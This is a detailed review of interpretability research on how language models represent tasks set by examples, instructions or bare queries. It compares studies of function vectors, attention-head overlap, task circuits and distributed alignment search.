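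The experiment shows that the state at the final colon does not contain the whole plan for a mixed task, and that the model normally gets the rest later. In an ordinary run, later tokens can attend to the examples in the prompt again. In the patched run, the model has only the inserted state and the text it has written since, so these failures do not mean that a model normally loses track of its task.

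An intervention at the last token of the prompt may therefore affect only the beginning of a long response. If it doesn't affect the third sentence, the model may have represented the task for that sentence at a later token. Li and colleagues recommend restoring the task representation at the boundaries between subtasks when steering a model. Todd and colleagues had done something similar in their tests on ordinary sentences, where they added the function vector again for every new token. The English–French vector then sometimes made GPT-J continue in French beyond the single word it was supposed to translate.

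The boundaries in these experiments were easy to find because commas separated the answers, each a word or short phrase. When a model is told to write four polite sentences, no such marker shows where politeness becomes relevant. Li and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to natural text like this, where tasks do not divide cleanly. They also examined one token and one layer at a time, so they could have missed representations spread across multiple tokens or layers.

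## Does an instruction create the same task representation as a set of examples?

A function vector taken from worked examples can make a model name Kenya's capital when the prompt contains only "Kenya:". If the instruction "Name the capital of Kenya" leads the model to build the same vector, much of what researchers have learned from prompts with examples should also hold for instructions. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* by extracting function vectors from both kinds of prompt for the same tasks. The vectors came from mostly different attention heads, and the researchers concluded that the two kinds of prompt do not produce a common representation, at least in the form of function vectors. Other researchers, who define a task representation differently, have found that the representations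 from instructions and examples have much more in common.

### Extracting a function vector from an instruction

Todd and colleagues scored each attention head by patching its average output from prompts with correct examples into prompts with shuffled answers. Applying this method to instructions requires equivalents of both kinds of prompt.

To replace the correct examples with instructions, Davidson and colleagues showed examples of each task to Llama-3.1-405B, a much larger model than those they were studying, and asked it to write instructions for a smaller model. This produced about 200 short instructions per task before they removed duplicates, and they repeated the procedure without a length limit. For capitals, the instructions ranged from "Map country names to their capitals" to the vaguer "Identify the administrative center". For each model and task, they kept the five instructions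 that produced the highest accuracy and averaged the head outputs over 100 prompts that the model had answered correctly.

Uninformative prompts were harder to design for instructions than for examples. Shuffling the answers in a list of examples breaks the relation but keeps the words, length and layout, and an instruction has no obvious equivalent. Deleting the instruction shortens the prompt, while scrambling its words leaves "country" and "capital" in place, which may be enough to identify the task. Replacing it with other text removes more than the task, so a head could score well by restoring something else that the new text lacks. The researchers therefore used three kinds of replacement, each roughly matched to the original instruction in length and in the probability the model assigned to it. The examples below are replacements for "Country to capital city correlation".

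| Replacement | Example | What it keeps besides length and probability |
|---|---|---|
| Equally probable tokens | ields Plug AD Allman | Nothing meaningful |
| Real text from Wikipedia | Critic Grace Dent has | Ordinary language |
| Instruction for another task | English to German dictionary lookup | Ordinary language and the fact that there is a task |

A head can score well against random tokens or an encyclopedia fragment by signalling that there is some task to perform, but to score well against an instruction for another task, it has to help specify which task. Davidson and colleagues found that the top heads differed little between the baselines, although instructions for other tasks gave somewhat different results. They averaged the scores over all three baselines and both instruction lengths, which makes the ranking less dependent on any one choice. However, a list of examples with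 shuffled answers still looks like a task, so its closest counterpart is an instruction for another task. Some of the difference between the two sets of heads may therefore come from the baselines.

### How well the instruction vectors work

Davidson and colleagues studied 12 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama family and from OLMo-2, whose developers released its intermediate training stages. They used 50 datasets from Todd and colleagues' collection. For each model, they built the function vectors from the 20 heads with the highest average scores and added them a third of the way through the layers. They tested instruction vectors mainly on bare queries such as "Q: Kenya A:", and example vectors mainly on prompts containing ten examples with shuffled answers.

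In the best models, instruction vectors raised accuracy on bare queries from below 20% to above 50%. The researchers were surprised that 20 attention heads could do this, because they had expected the many ways of wording an instruction to make its representation too spread out to capture. The vectors were still less effective than the instructions themselves. With the five best instructions in the prompt, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 83% accuracy and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 85%.

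Both kinds of vector also did worse when the researchers tested them in the other's setting, and the drop was larger for instruction vectors. If the two prompts produced interchangeable task representations, the source of the vector should have mattered less. But the two tests differ in difficulty as well as format, because prompts with shuffled answers contain misleading evidence that a vector has to overcome, while a bare query contains none.

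Instruction vectors worked better in post-trained models than in base models. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the instruction vector did poorly at the standard depth. It worked best after layer 15 of 32, while the example vector worked best after layer 8.

### Mostly different heads, but far more overlap than chance

The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples had 7 heads in common in each of the two Llama-3.2-3B models (base and post-trained), and only 4 in each of the two Llama-3.1-8B models. Davidson and colleagues correctly describe the sets as mostly distinct, but the sets still overlap more than chance would predict. Each model has hundreds of heads, so two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one on average.

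The amount of overlap to expect by chance is simple to calculate. (The calculation is not from their paper.) Llama-3.2-3B has 28 layers with 24 heads each, or 672 heads. If someone picks 20 of them at random, each has a 20 in 672 chance of also being in a fixed set of 20, so the expected overlap is

$$\frac{20 \times 20}{672} \approx 0.60$$

The same calculation for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, gives 0.39. The last column below uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing without replacement.

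| Model | Heads in total | Shared heads out of 20 | Expected by chance | Probability of at least this overlap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | 7 | 0.60 | About 4 in 10 million |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 4 | 0.39 | About 4 in 10,000 |

The overlap is therefore 10 to 12 times what chance would produce, even though 65–80% of the heads in each set are absent from the other. The two kinds of prompt share some mechanisms.

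Random selection is a weak baseline, though, because some heads affect the output on almost any prompt, so two unrelated tasks would probably share more heads than two random draws. A better comparison would be the overlap between the top heads for different tasks. It would also help to know how many heads two repetitions of the same procedure would share, since they probably wouldn't select the same 20. Davidson and colleagues ran each model on each dataset only once per setting, although the similar results across their baselines suggest that the instruction heads are fairly stable.

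Counting only the top 20 heads may also understate the overlap. In the four main models, the top 20 example heads had an average score 2.2 to 4.8 times as high as the top 20 instruction heads. Over the top 100, the ratio fell to between 1.8 and 3.4. The effect of instructions is spread over many more heads than the effect of examples, so the top 20 capture less of it. A head that ranks fifth for examples might rank thirtieth for instructions and not count as shared.

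However, a shared head may not contribute the same information under both prompts. The researchers compared the average outputs of the shared heads using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The outputs were more similar between short and long instructions than between instructions and examples. The similarity between instructions and examples was higher in later layers, where most shared heads were. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) similarly cautions that when several tasks share a head, the task may change which facts the head responds to and how its output affects later components, and counting shared heads would miss either change.

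### Swapping the heads

Davidson and colleagues also made two mixed vectors, using one kind of prompt to choose the heads and the other to record their outputs. For the first, they took the heads that scored highest on instructions and recorded their outputs on prompts with examples. For the second, they took the heads that scored highest on examples and recorded their outputs on instructions.

Both mixtures did worse than vectors whose heads and outputs came from the same kind of prompt. In most comparisons, performance dropped less when the vector combined instruction heads with outputs recorded on examples. Control vectors built from the heads with the least effect on either kind of prompt did no better than adding no vector. The researchers concluded that instructions rely on heads that also play a minor part in learning from examples, whereas the main heads for examples are less useful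 for instructions. They took this as support for the view that learning from examples is more basic to language models.

The head scores give less support to this asymmetry than it first appears. These are the average effects on the probability of the correct answer in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, in percentage points:

| | Tested on examples | Tested on instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Heads selected on examples | 2.56 | 0.27 |
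| Heads selected on instructions | 0.41 | 0.72 |

Davidson and colleagues report that instruction heads have a larger effect on examples (0.41 points) than example heads have on instructions (0.27 points). But the top heads generally have much larger effects on examples. Instruction heads have 16% of the effect that example heads have on examples (0.41 out of 2.56), while example heads have 37% of the effect that instruction heads have on instructions (0.27 out of 0.72). By this measure the asymmetry is reversed, as it is in the other three models for which the researchers give these scores.

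The accuracy results have a similar problem. Each swap changed both the heads and the outputs, so it is hard to tell which made the difference. The more successful mixture also contained outputs recorded on examples, which may carry a stronger signal. The experiment shows that the two sets of heads are not interchangeable, but it is only weak evidence that one mechanism is more basic.

### Adding both vectors

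If instruction and example vectors carry different information, adding both should help more than adding either one alone. Davidson and colleagues found that adding both did help more in three of their four main models, all except the base Llama-3.1-8B. The vectors did not seem to interfere with each other, even though the researchers extracted them separately and added them at the same layer.

But adding two vectors also makes the intervention larger. As a control, the researchers added the same vector twice, and in some models and tests this worked about as well as adding both. Doubling compared less well when they used the best layer for each model or tested a vector outside its own setting. They acknowledge that the larger intervention accounts for some of the gain from adding both vectors but leave open how much, so this gain is weaker evidence than the comparison of heads.

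### What post-training changes

Davidson and colleagues compared four stages of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model to see when instruction vectors become effective. Its developers trained the base model on sample responses to instructions (supervised fine-tuning), then trained it to favour preferred responses over rejected ones (direct preference optimisation), and finished with reinforcement learning. Instruction vectors improved after supervised fine-tuning and again after direct preference optimisation, but reinforcement learning made little difference. Example vectors worked at all four stages.

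The model could already follow instructions for these tasks before those two stages. Its average accuracy with the five best instructions was 82% as a base model and 83–84% at each later stage. Post-training made the extracted vector more effective without making the model much better at the tasks, so a model may be able to follow an instruction even if its instruction vector is weak. Llama 2 improved much more, from 58% to 77%, so base model accuracy varies between families.

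One possible explanation is that post-training moves task information to places where the method can use it better. In the base models, instruction-specific heads were on average several layers deeper than example-specific heads, but in the post-trained models the average depths were almost the same. A vector from deep heads may not suit an earlier layer, which would fit the poor result for base Llama-3.1-8B.

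Davidson and colleagues also took instruction vectors from post-trained models and added them to the corresponding base models. In Llama 2, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2, this raised accuracy on bare queries almost to the level the vectors reached in the post-trained models. In the Llama-3.2 models, it had little or a slightly negative effect. The transferred vector worked in the Llama-3.1-8B base model even though that model's own instruction vector had done poorly at the same depth. The base model's later layers could evidently use task information in this form, but its heads did not supply it effectively.

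In the four main models, post-training did not change the number of shared heads or make the outputs of those heads more similar under the two kinds of prompt. Davidson and colleagues infer that post-training adds a separate way of identifying the task and leaves the mechanism for examples largely unchanged. They did not determine what changes in the model to produce this.

### How far the conclusion reaches

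The tasks were short and simple. Davidson and colleagues left out six classification tasks, including sentiment, because their generated instructions often did not specify the expected form of the answer. Examples show that form, so leaving these tasks out made the comparison fairer but removed a practical difference between the prompts. No model had more than 8 billion parameters, and all the instruction prompts used the same layout. The researchers also say that their method did not find a common task representation, but that they cannot prove none exists.

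Function vectors include only heads that have a large average effect on the correct answer when patched one at a time. Instructions and examples could share a representation in other heads, in the feedforward layers, or across many components that each contribute a little.

### Heads that put the task into words

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for heads whose output describes the task. They applied the logit lens to individual heads and checked whether any of the top ten tokens matched a list of words for the task, such as "opposite" or "reverse" for antonyms. They called a head a "lexical task head" for a prompt type if it passed this check on at least 10% of prompts of that type. The output of one head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct decoded to "cities" both for "The capital city of Japan is" and for "England: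 London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". On prompts about who makes a product, the same head's output decoded to "companies".

Yang and colleagues found that instructions and examples shared an average of 73% of a task's lexical task heads across 17 tasks. In the same model, Davidson and colleagues had found that only 4 of their top 20 function vector heads were shared. These results are compatible because Yang and colleagues' lexical heads were largely separate from the top 20 function vector heads.

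The criterion is generous, since a head meets it with only one matching token in ten on a tenth of the prompts. Some heads may just repeat words from the prompt. When the task was to name a park's country from examples, several of the listed heads decoded to "national", a word in every park's name. The token "cities" fits the answers London and Seoul as well as it fits the task. Yang and colleagues also counted unfinished sentences such as "The capital city of Japan is" as instructions, although these name the task without requesting anything.

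Their patching experiment is better evidence for a common representation. They recorded the lexical heads' average outputs on one type of prompt, scaled them up and patched them into bare queries such as "Japan:". Outputs from examples and from several wordings of an instruction had similar effects on accuracy. Outputs from a related task, such as naming the country's currency, did not have this effect, so the heads carried task-specific information. But the intervention recovered from about 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task, so the lexical heads are an important part of the mechanism for only some tasks.

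Lexical heads may also explain why equivalent prompts can give very different results. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on antonyms varied up to fourfold with the wording of the instruction or the number of examples. Prompts that led to correct answers activated more lexical heads, and more strongly. Scaling up these heads' outputs fixed some of the prompts that had failed. It also led more "retrieval heads", whose outputs decode to the answer itself, to pick out the correct answer. Yang and colleagues infer that lexical heads guide retrieval by indicating which fact about a subject, such as Japan, the model needs.

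Examples can also activate the wrong task. In "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the intended relation is between a product and its maker, but the missile example suggests a relation between a product and its country. The model answered "America" instead of "Dodge". Ambiguous prompts like this activated the heads for the intended task less and the heads for the competing task more. An instruction that named the relation would avoid the problem, which suggests one way instructions and examples can differ even when they use the same heads.

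The two studies are compatible with a model that identifies the task differently from an instruction than from examples, then uses more of the same components to retrieve the answer. Yang and colleagues expect the first step to differ because the model has to infer the task from examples but can read it from an instruction. They found that the two kinds of prompt share retrieval heads. But no one has traced the complete path from an instruction through function vector heads and lexical heads to the answer.

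### When only the layout changes

The format of a prompt can change a function vector even when every prompt contains examples. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) presented seven relations, such as antonyms and plurals, as open-ended questions in English and in another language, and as multiple-choice questions in English. Their models had 7 to 72 billion parameters, including some larger than those Davidson and colleagues used.

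Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from open questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. Vectors for different relations in the same format could be much more similar. The format also affected what the vectors did. An antonym vector from multiple-choice prompts made Llama-3.1-70B more likely to produce an opening bracket, which preceded the answer letter in those prompts. An antonym vector from French prompts made French antonyms more likely.

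Instructions and examples differ in layout and length as well as in how they specify the task. If changing an open question to a multiple-choice one alters the vector this much, some of the difference that Davidson and colleagues found between instructions and examples may come from format.

Opiełka and colleagues also searched for heads that represent a relation in the same way across formats. For each head, they compared the outputs for every pair of prompts and checked whether they were more similar when the prompts shared a relation. They call the sum of the best heads' outputs a concept vector. These heads were almost entirely different from the function vector heads. The top 20 of each kind shared one head in Llama-3.1-8B and none in the 70-billion-parameter version.

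The concept vectors' effects were more consistent across formats but weaker. They could shift a model towards one of two tasks already in its prompt, but had little effect when the prompt contained only a query. The model evidently contains a more abstract representation of the task, but these experiments provide no evidence that this representation can trigger the task by itself. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that it may help identify the task or serve as a backup.

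Perpendicular vectors can come from the same heads. When the researchers patched head outputs from one format into another in Llama-3.1-70B, the most effective heads were again largely function vector heads. Patching from multiple-choice prompts into open questions in English raised the probability of the correct answer by as much as 0.23, but the largest effect of patching the other way was 0.02. Heads whose outputs are quite different in two formats can therefore still transfer some task information between them. A small shared component might be enough for this, since cosine similarity depends on the whole vector, including parts that only encode the format.

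### From text to images

Models that accept images allow a greater change of format, from text to images. Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, gave a model text examples such as "Greece: Athens" and saved its state just before the last answer. They then inserted that state while the model processed an image representing a country, with no other indication of the task. Like Hendel and colleagues, they replaced the entire residual stream at one token and layer, so they did not have to select attention heads.

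Over six tasks, this gave an average accuracy of 51% in Idefics2, the best of the three models tested. Putting the same text examples in the prompt before the image gave only 18%, because the model often described the image or repeated its input. Image examples gave 43%. A task representation formed from text can therefore transfer to images, but the model usually failed to apply it without help.

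Luo and colleagues also derived task vectors from instructions alone, and found that averaging an instruction vector with an example vector reduced the number of examples needed. They conclude that examples and instructions, in text or images, lead to a shared task vector. Their method measures something different from that of Davidson and colleagues, so the two seemingly conflicting results could both be right. Because the residual stream is a sum, different heads can produce similar states. The whole state also includes the output of feedforward layers and of heads outside the top 20, which could contain a common representation that a function vector omits.

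Circuit comparisons suggest that a shared internal state may not mean a shared mechanism. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) compares how vision-language models handle text and image versions of five question-answering tasks, including counting objects, and reports different circuits for the two versions. Largely separate circuits could still produce states that later layers treat alike.

Davidson and colleagues did not ablate the heads they found, so their results show which heads can supply task information but not which are necessary. The case for separate mechanisms would be much stronger if ablating the example heads severely reduced performance with examples but had little effect on performance with instructions, and ablating the instruction heads did the opposite. If the lexical heads are as widely shared as Yang and colleagues' results suggest, ablating them should reduce performance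 with both examples and instructions.

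## How does a model perform a task when the prompt contains no examples?

A model can complete "The capital of Kenya is" without an example or a request by drawing on pretraining, the long first stage of training in which it learns to predict ordinary text. During pretraining, it can learn both that Nairobi is Kenya's capital and that sentences like this one usually continue with the name of a city. The wording then indicates which fact about Kenya to retrieve. If the prompt is only "Kenya:", models usually fail because the same knowledge is in the weights but the prompt doesn't indicate that the answer should be the capital.

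An explicit instruction can also specify a task, including one the model has not seen before. For example, a user can tell the model to answer "yes" only to prices between $2.13 and $6.48, a rule unlikely to appear in its training data. Zero-shot success can therefore come from knowledge and patterns of behavior learned in pretraining, from cues in the wording of the query, or from an instruction. Most prompts combine these sources, so a correct answer rarely shows how much each contributed.

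### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish two ways in which examples can help. In task recognition, the examples remind the model of a task it already knows, and it applies what it learned in pretraining. In task learning, the model picks up a new mapping from inputs to labels. If a model only recognises the task, it should not matter which label goes with which input:

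$$p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i, y_i\}) = p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the inputs and labels in the examples, and $y$ is the label the model predicts for a new input $x_{\text{test}}$. The researchers separated the two abilities by changing the labels.

| Labels | Illustration | What can help the model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The movie is great. The sentiment is positive | Recognition and learning |
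| Random | The movie is great. The sentiment is negative | Recognition |
| Arbitrary symbols | The movie is great. 1 | Learning |

Each prompt used a new assignment of symbols to labels, because models tended to associate even "0" with "negative". The experiments covered models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters and 16 classification datasets. With random labels, the smallest GPT-3 model beat chance by about 10 percentage points after eight examples, but larger models and more examples did little better. With symbols, small models gained almost nothing from extra examples, while large models improved steeply. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model was as accurate with symbols as with correct, natural labels.

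A model without examples can still recognise a task, but it has no input–label pairs to learn from. Pan and colleagues' experiment probably overstates how much recognition depends on examples, because the prompts with random labels kept phrases such as "The sentiment is", which identify the task by themselves. The prompts with symbols left these phrases out. Pan and colleagues also studied only behaviour, and they acknowledge that apparent learning might be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model maps a new pattern onto concepts from pretraining. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reports that task recognition and learning from examples compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition is associated with worse performance on prompts with examples.

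### When examples contradict what the model knows

*Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) used consistently false labels to study how examples override prior knowledge. In a sentiment task, for example, every positive sentence in the prompt was labeled "negative" and vice versa. With 40 such examples, GPT-J's accuracy averaged 28 points lower across 14 datasets than with correct examples. On tasks with more than two labels, the model increasingly chose the false label that the pattern predicted, which confusion alone would not explain.

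The researchers applied the logit lens at each layer to see at which layer the false labels took effect. Accuracy was similar with true and false labels until about layer 13, then diverged. When they zeroed everything after layer 16, accuracy with false labels rose from 37.4% to 47.7%, while accuracy with true labels fell only from 65.5% to 64.0%. Zeroing just the late attention heads had almost the same effect, and zeroing just the late feedforward layers had very little effect.

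Halawi and colleagues traced part of the problem to what they call false induction heads, which attend to the labels of earlier inputs in the same class and promote those labels. In a toy dataset that labelled vegetables "sport", such a head would attend from "beet" to the "sport" that followed "tomato" and "garlic". Ablating the five strongest of these heads in GPT-J closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap over the 14 datasets, while ablating five random heads barely helped. The researchers chose the heads using only the toy dataset, which makes the result on the other datasets more convincing.

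The evidence partly supports the reading that the model works out the right answer and then discards it in favour of the pattern. Removing the late layers recovered only about 10 of the 28 lost points, so either the false examples also do damage earlier or the right answer was never fully available before the late layers. Another test supports a role for prior knowledge. When the researchers replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" in one dataset and again gave false examples, the intermediate layers did no better than chance. The layers' earlier success evidently depended on what the model already associated with the label words, and a model with no examples has to depend on the same associations.

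### Whether the same heads matter with and without examples

An early comparison used OPT-66B, a base model with 66 billion parameters. Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, tested it on 14 question-answering and reasoning datasets with zero, one and five examples in the prompt. (They call all three settings in-context learning, a wider use of the term than the one here.) The model has 4,608 attention heads, too many to ablate one by one on every dataset, so they estimated each head's importance from gradients:

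$$I_h = \mathbb{E}\left|\,A_h^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_h}\right|$$

$A_h$ is the head's output and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the correct answer. The product approximates how much the loss would change if the head's output shrank to zero. Because of the absolute value, a head that hurts performance can score as highly as one that helps.

Bansal and colleagues then removed heads in steps of 10%, starting with the least important. Average accuracy changed little until about 70% of the heads were gone. When they removed feedforward layers instead, accuracy held only until about 20% were gone for prompts without examples, or 10% for prompts with examples.

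The study ranked attention heads by importance in each setting and correlated the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average correlation was 0.39 between zero and one example, 0.37 between zero and five, and 0.41 between one and five. Going from no examples to one changed the ranking about as much as going from one to five, so the results show no sign of a sharp break between zero-shot prompts and prompts with examples. However, heads that mattered with examples tended to score higher on prefix matching, the attention pattern of induction heads.

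All three correlations are modest and hard to judge without knowing how closely two rankings from the same setting would agree. Some heads also seem to matter for almost every task. When the prompt contained no examples, the top 30% of heads for a reading comprehension dataset overlapped by 71% and 76% with the top 30% for two other datasets. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it covers one base model from 2022 and its scores do not show what any head does.

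Few researchers have since compared circuits for the same task with and without examples. Davidson and colleagues compared examples with instructions, not with bare queries. *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (2025) reports that ablating induction heads in zero-shot prompts has practically no effect on how well the model's internal states separate the possible answers. Ablating random heads has just as little effect. Induction heads presumably matter so little here because the prompt contains no examples for them to copy from.

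*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports the most direct test, which uses abstract rules. Under the rule ABA, a model that sees "lamp river" should continue with "lamp", and under ABB with "river". Without examples, the model followed ABA 1% of the time and ABB 8% of the time, as expected, since two words alone do not specify a rule. The experimenters then recorded the outputs of 16 of the model's 208 attention heads on prompts with ten examples and patched them into the model as it processed the query without examples. Accuracy rose to 56% for ABA and 73% for ABB, while patching random heads left it below 1% for ABA. Evidently, the later parts of the model could apply the rule to a query without examples once they received information about which rule to use. But because the model rarely succeeded without examples before patching, the experiment does not show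 which heads it uses for tasks it can already do without them.

### What a circuit for one template explains

Some of the best-known circuits come from prompts with neither examples nor instructions. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model ranked the correct name, here "Mary", above the other name 99.3% of the time. The circuit found for this task, called indirect object identification, contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads.

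At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has already occurred. Induction heads help to flag this repetition instead of predicting the next word. Inhibition heads then carry the information to the last token and turn the attention of the "name mover" heads away from "John". The name movers attend to "Mary" instead and copy it to the output. When the researchers ablated the name movers, backup heads took over the copying, a clear case of self-repair. The circuit performed well on several checks but failed the most demanding ones.

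The choice of comparison prompts limits what this circuit can explain. Wang and colleagues found the heads by patching in activations from sentences that followed the same template but had three unrelated names. Those sentences have the same grammar, so the patching left in place whatever leads the model to predict a name. The circuit therefore explains how the model chooses between "Mary" and "John", but not how it determines that a name should come next, which is how it identifies the task in a zero-shot prompt.

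All their sentences also came from 15 similar templates. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tests variants that mention Mary again before John gives the drink, for instance by adding that she was happy. Both names then occur twice, so ruling out the repeated name no longer gives an answer. According to a later review in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), the model still reused the circuit, with additional input connections. The heads were therefore less tied to the original template than the algorithm researchers had used to describe them.

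### Reuse between tasks

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether a task that looks quite different would use the same heads. They reproduced the name circuit in the larger GPT-2 Medium and compared it with the circuit for prompts that list three coloured objects and ask for the colour of one. Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 (78%) were in both. In the colour task, three heads that gather information from the question replaced the inhibition heads and one head that lowers the logit of whatever it attends to.

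The colour prompts contained one worked example and the name prompts contained none, so this reuse occurs both with and without examples. The example was included to make the model answer with a colour. The model always named one of the three candidate colours, but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the logit-lowering head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7% with no new errors.

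The researchers needed to know the right answers to make this intervention, so it doesn't show that the model could have corrected itself. But it did make the name movers pay less attention to the wrong colours, as expected from the name circuit. An explanation found on one kind of prompt therefore correctly predicted the effect of an intervention on another, which has been shown for few circuits.

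Other comparisons find less sharing. Merullo and colleagues note that the published circuit for a "greater than" task in GPT-2 small has essentially no heads in common with the name circuit. In *K-MSHC* (2025), grammar and arithmetic tasks in a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters shared about 20% of their heads when the count included weaker ones, but very few of their strongest heads. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that feedforward layers make up most of what circuits for different tasks have in common, while attention heads are mostly specific to a task. Studies that count only heads would miss this overlap. But a feedforward layer is very large, and two tasks can both depend on one without using the same part of it.

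A task may not have a single circuit. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) finds little overlap between the circuits for different templates of the same task, and concludes that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), by contrast, finds that for subject-verb agreement, activations patched from one template into another mostly worked about as well as activations from the same template. The circuit still failed when an adverb came just before the verb. The two studies use different tasks and measures, so both results could hold.

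### Wording that should not matter

Details of a query that are irrelevant to the task can also affect the answer. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 46 models everyday problems such as "The painting is North of Ali. Ali turns around. The painting is ___ Ali". Turning around does not change which way is north, so the answer is the same for a painting as for a city, but models did better with cities. In Gemma-4-12b, the logit of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one averaged −7.3 for nearby objects and −2.5 for distant places. The model therefore favoured the wrong answer in both cases, but much more strongly for nearby objects.

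To find the heads responsible, Studdiford and Lupyan patched each head's output from altered versions of a problem. Some versions changed the relation, such as "North" to "South", and others changed only the content, such as "painting" to "mountain". Removing the heads that responded mainly to content lowered the model's accuracy and made its answers less like those of human participants, who made similar mistakes. Both effects were larger than when removing random heads or heads that responded mainly to the relation, though the effect on accuracy was statistically weaker.

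The models contained heads that tracked the relation, so they represented the abstract structure of the problem to some extent. But their answers depended heavily on the associations that particular words had acquired in pretraining. This makes it hard to clearly separate cues in the wording of a zero-shot prompt from prior knowledge, since a cue works only through associations the model has already learned.

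### A rule that exists only in the instruction

A model can't learn an arbitrary price range from pretraining, so a task that uses one shows more clearly what an instruction contributes. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested Alpaca, a version of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA trained to follow instructions. Each prompt contained an amount, a price range (such as 1.30 to 8.55 dollars), and an instruction to answer yes if the amount fell within the range and no if it did not. The range and the amount changed from prompt to prompt. Alpaca answered 85% of the prompts correctly.

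The researchers began with four hypotheses about what the model computes to reach its answer. It might check whether the amount is above the lower limit, or check it against each limit separately. It might calculate the midpoint of the range and compare distances from it, or represent the range as one unit. All four procedures solve the task perfectly, so correct answers are not enough to distinguish them.

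Swapping an intermediate result between two prompts can show whether a model checks the lower limit of a range or represents only the range or its midpoint. Suppose both prompts ask whether an amount is between $3 and $7, and the amount is $2 in the first and $9 in the second. The answer to both is no. If the model checks the lower limit, $2 fails and $9 passes. Copying the result of the check from the second prompt to the first should then change the first answer to yes, because $2 is also below the upper limit. If the model represents only the range or its midpoint, copying that representation should change nothing, since the range is the same in both prompts.

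To make such a swap inside a network, researchers have to know where the check is stored, and it may be spread over many of the 4,096 numbers in Alpaca's residual stream. Wu and colleagues' method, Boundless Distributed Alignment Search, looks for it by gradient descent. It learns a rotation $R$, which describes each activation along new axes, and a mask $m$, which selects the axes that hold the variable. The swap replaces the selected part of the first prompt's activation, $h_{\text{base}}$, with the corresponding part from the second, $h_{\text{source}}$:

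$$h_{\text{new}} = R^{-1}\big[(1-m)\odot R\,h_{\text{base}} + m \odot R\,h_{\text{source}}\big]$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. Training adjusts $R$ and $m$ so that Alpaca's answer after the swap matches the hypothesis's prediction as often as possible. The researchers then measured how often the two matched on new pairs of prompts, a score they call interchange intervention accuracy. They searched seven layers and every token from the amount to the end of the prompt.

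| Hypothesis | Variable to be located | Best score | Score with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | Whether the amount is above it | 0.90 | About 0.50 |
| Both limits | Two separate checks | 0.86 | About 0.50 |
| Midpoint | The middle of the range | 0.70 | About 0.60 |
| Whole range | The range as one unit | 0.72 | About 0.60 |

The evidence clearly favours the explanation that the model checks the amount against the limits. These checks appeared around layer 10, one or two tokens after the amount, and later at the final token. Each check took up only 5–10% of the activation space. The scores are somewhat inflated because each is the highest across all the tokens and layers searched and three training runs.

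A search this flexible might find structure that the model does not use. Wu and colleagues ran it on a LLaMA network with random weights, which cannot do the task, and still got scores as high as 0.69. Those scores fell to zero when the prompts changed, so success on changed prompts is much better evidence that the model uses the structure than the original score is.

Alpaca's matches passed these tests. A rotation learned on the range $5.49 to $8.49 worked equally well on $2.51 to $5.51, with a score of 0.95. For the hypothesis with both limits, the score was 0.83 both when irrelevant text preceded the instruction and when the instruction asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". With the changed answer words, the match weakened only near the final layers at the last token. The model apparently performs the check the same way whichever answer words are required, and brings in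 those words late.

This is some of the strongest evidence that an instruction can set up a specific computation inside a model, and that the computation persists when the wording changes. However, the method locates the result of a comparison, not the heads or feedforward layers that make it. Wu and colleagues also had to keep the price range between $2.50 and $7.50 wide, because Alpaca made too many errors outside those limits. They gave the range only in instructions. Researchers could use the rotation learned on those instructions to test whether a model makes the same checks in the same place when it has to infer the range from labelled prices.

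## How does a model keep to an instruction while it writes?

The instruction "Describe Kenya as JSON, in under 50 words, without mentioning safaris" sets a task and three constraints, which the model has to follow until the response ends. Researchers can push models towards many such constraints by adding a vector to their activations, which is called steering. They can also train probes to distinguish compliant responses from non-compliant ones. But steering alone usually works less well than writing the instruction in the prompt, and a probe's success reveals little about how the model keeps to a constraint.

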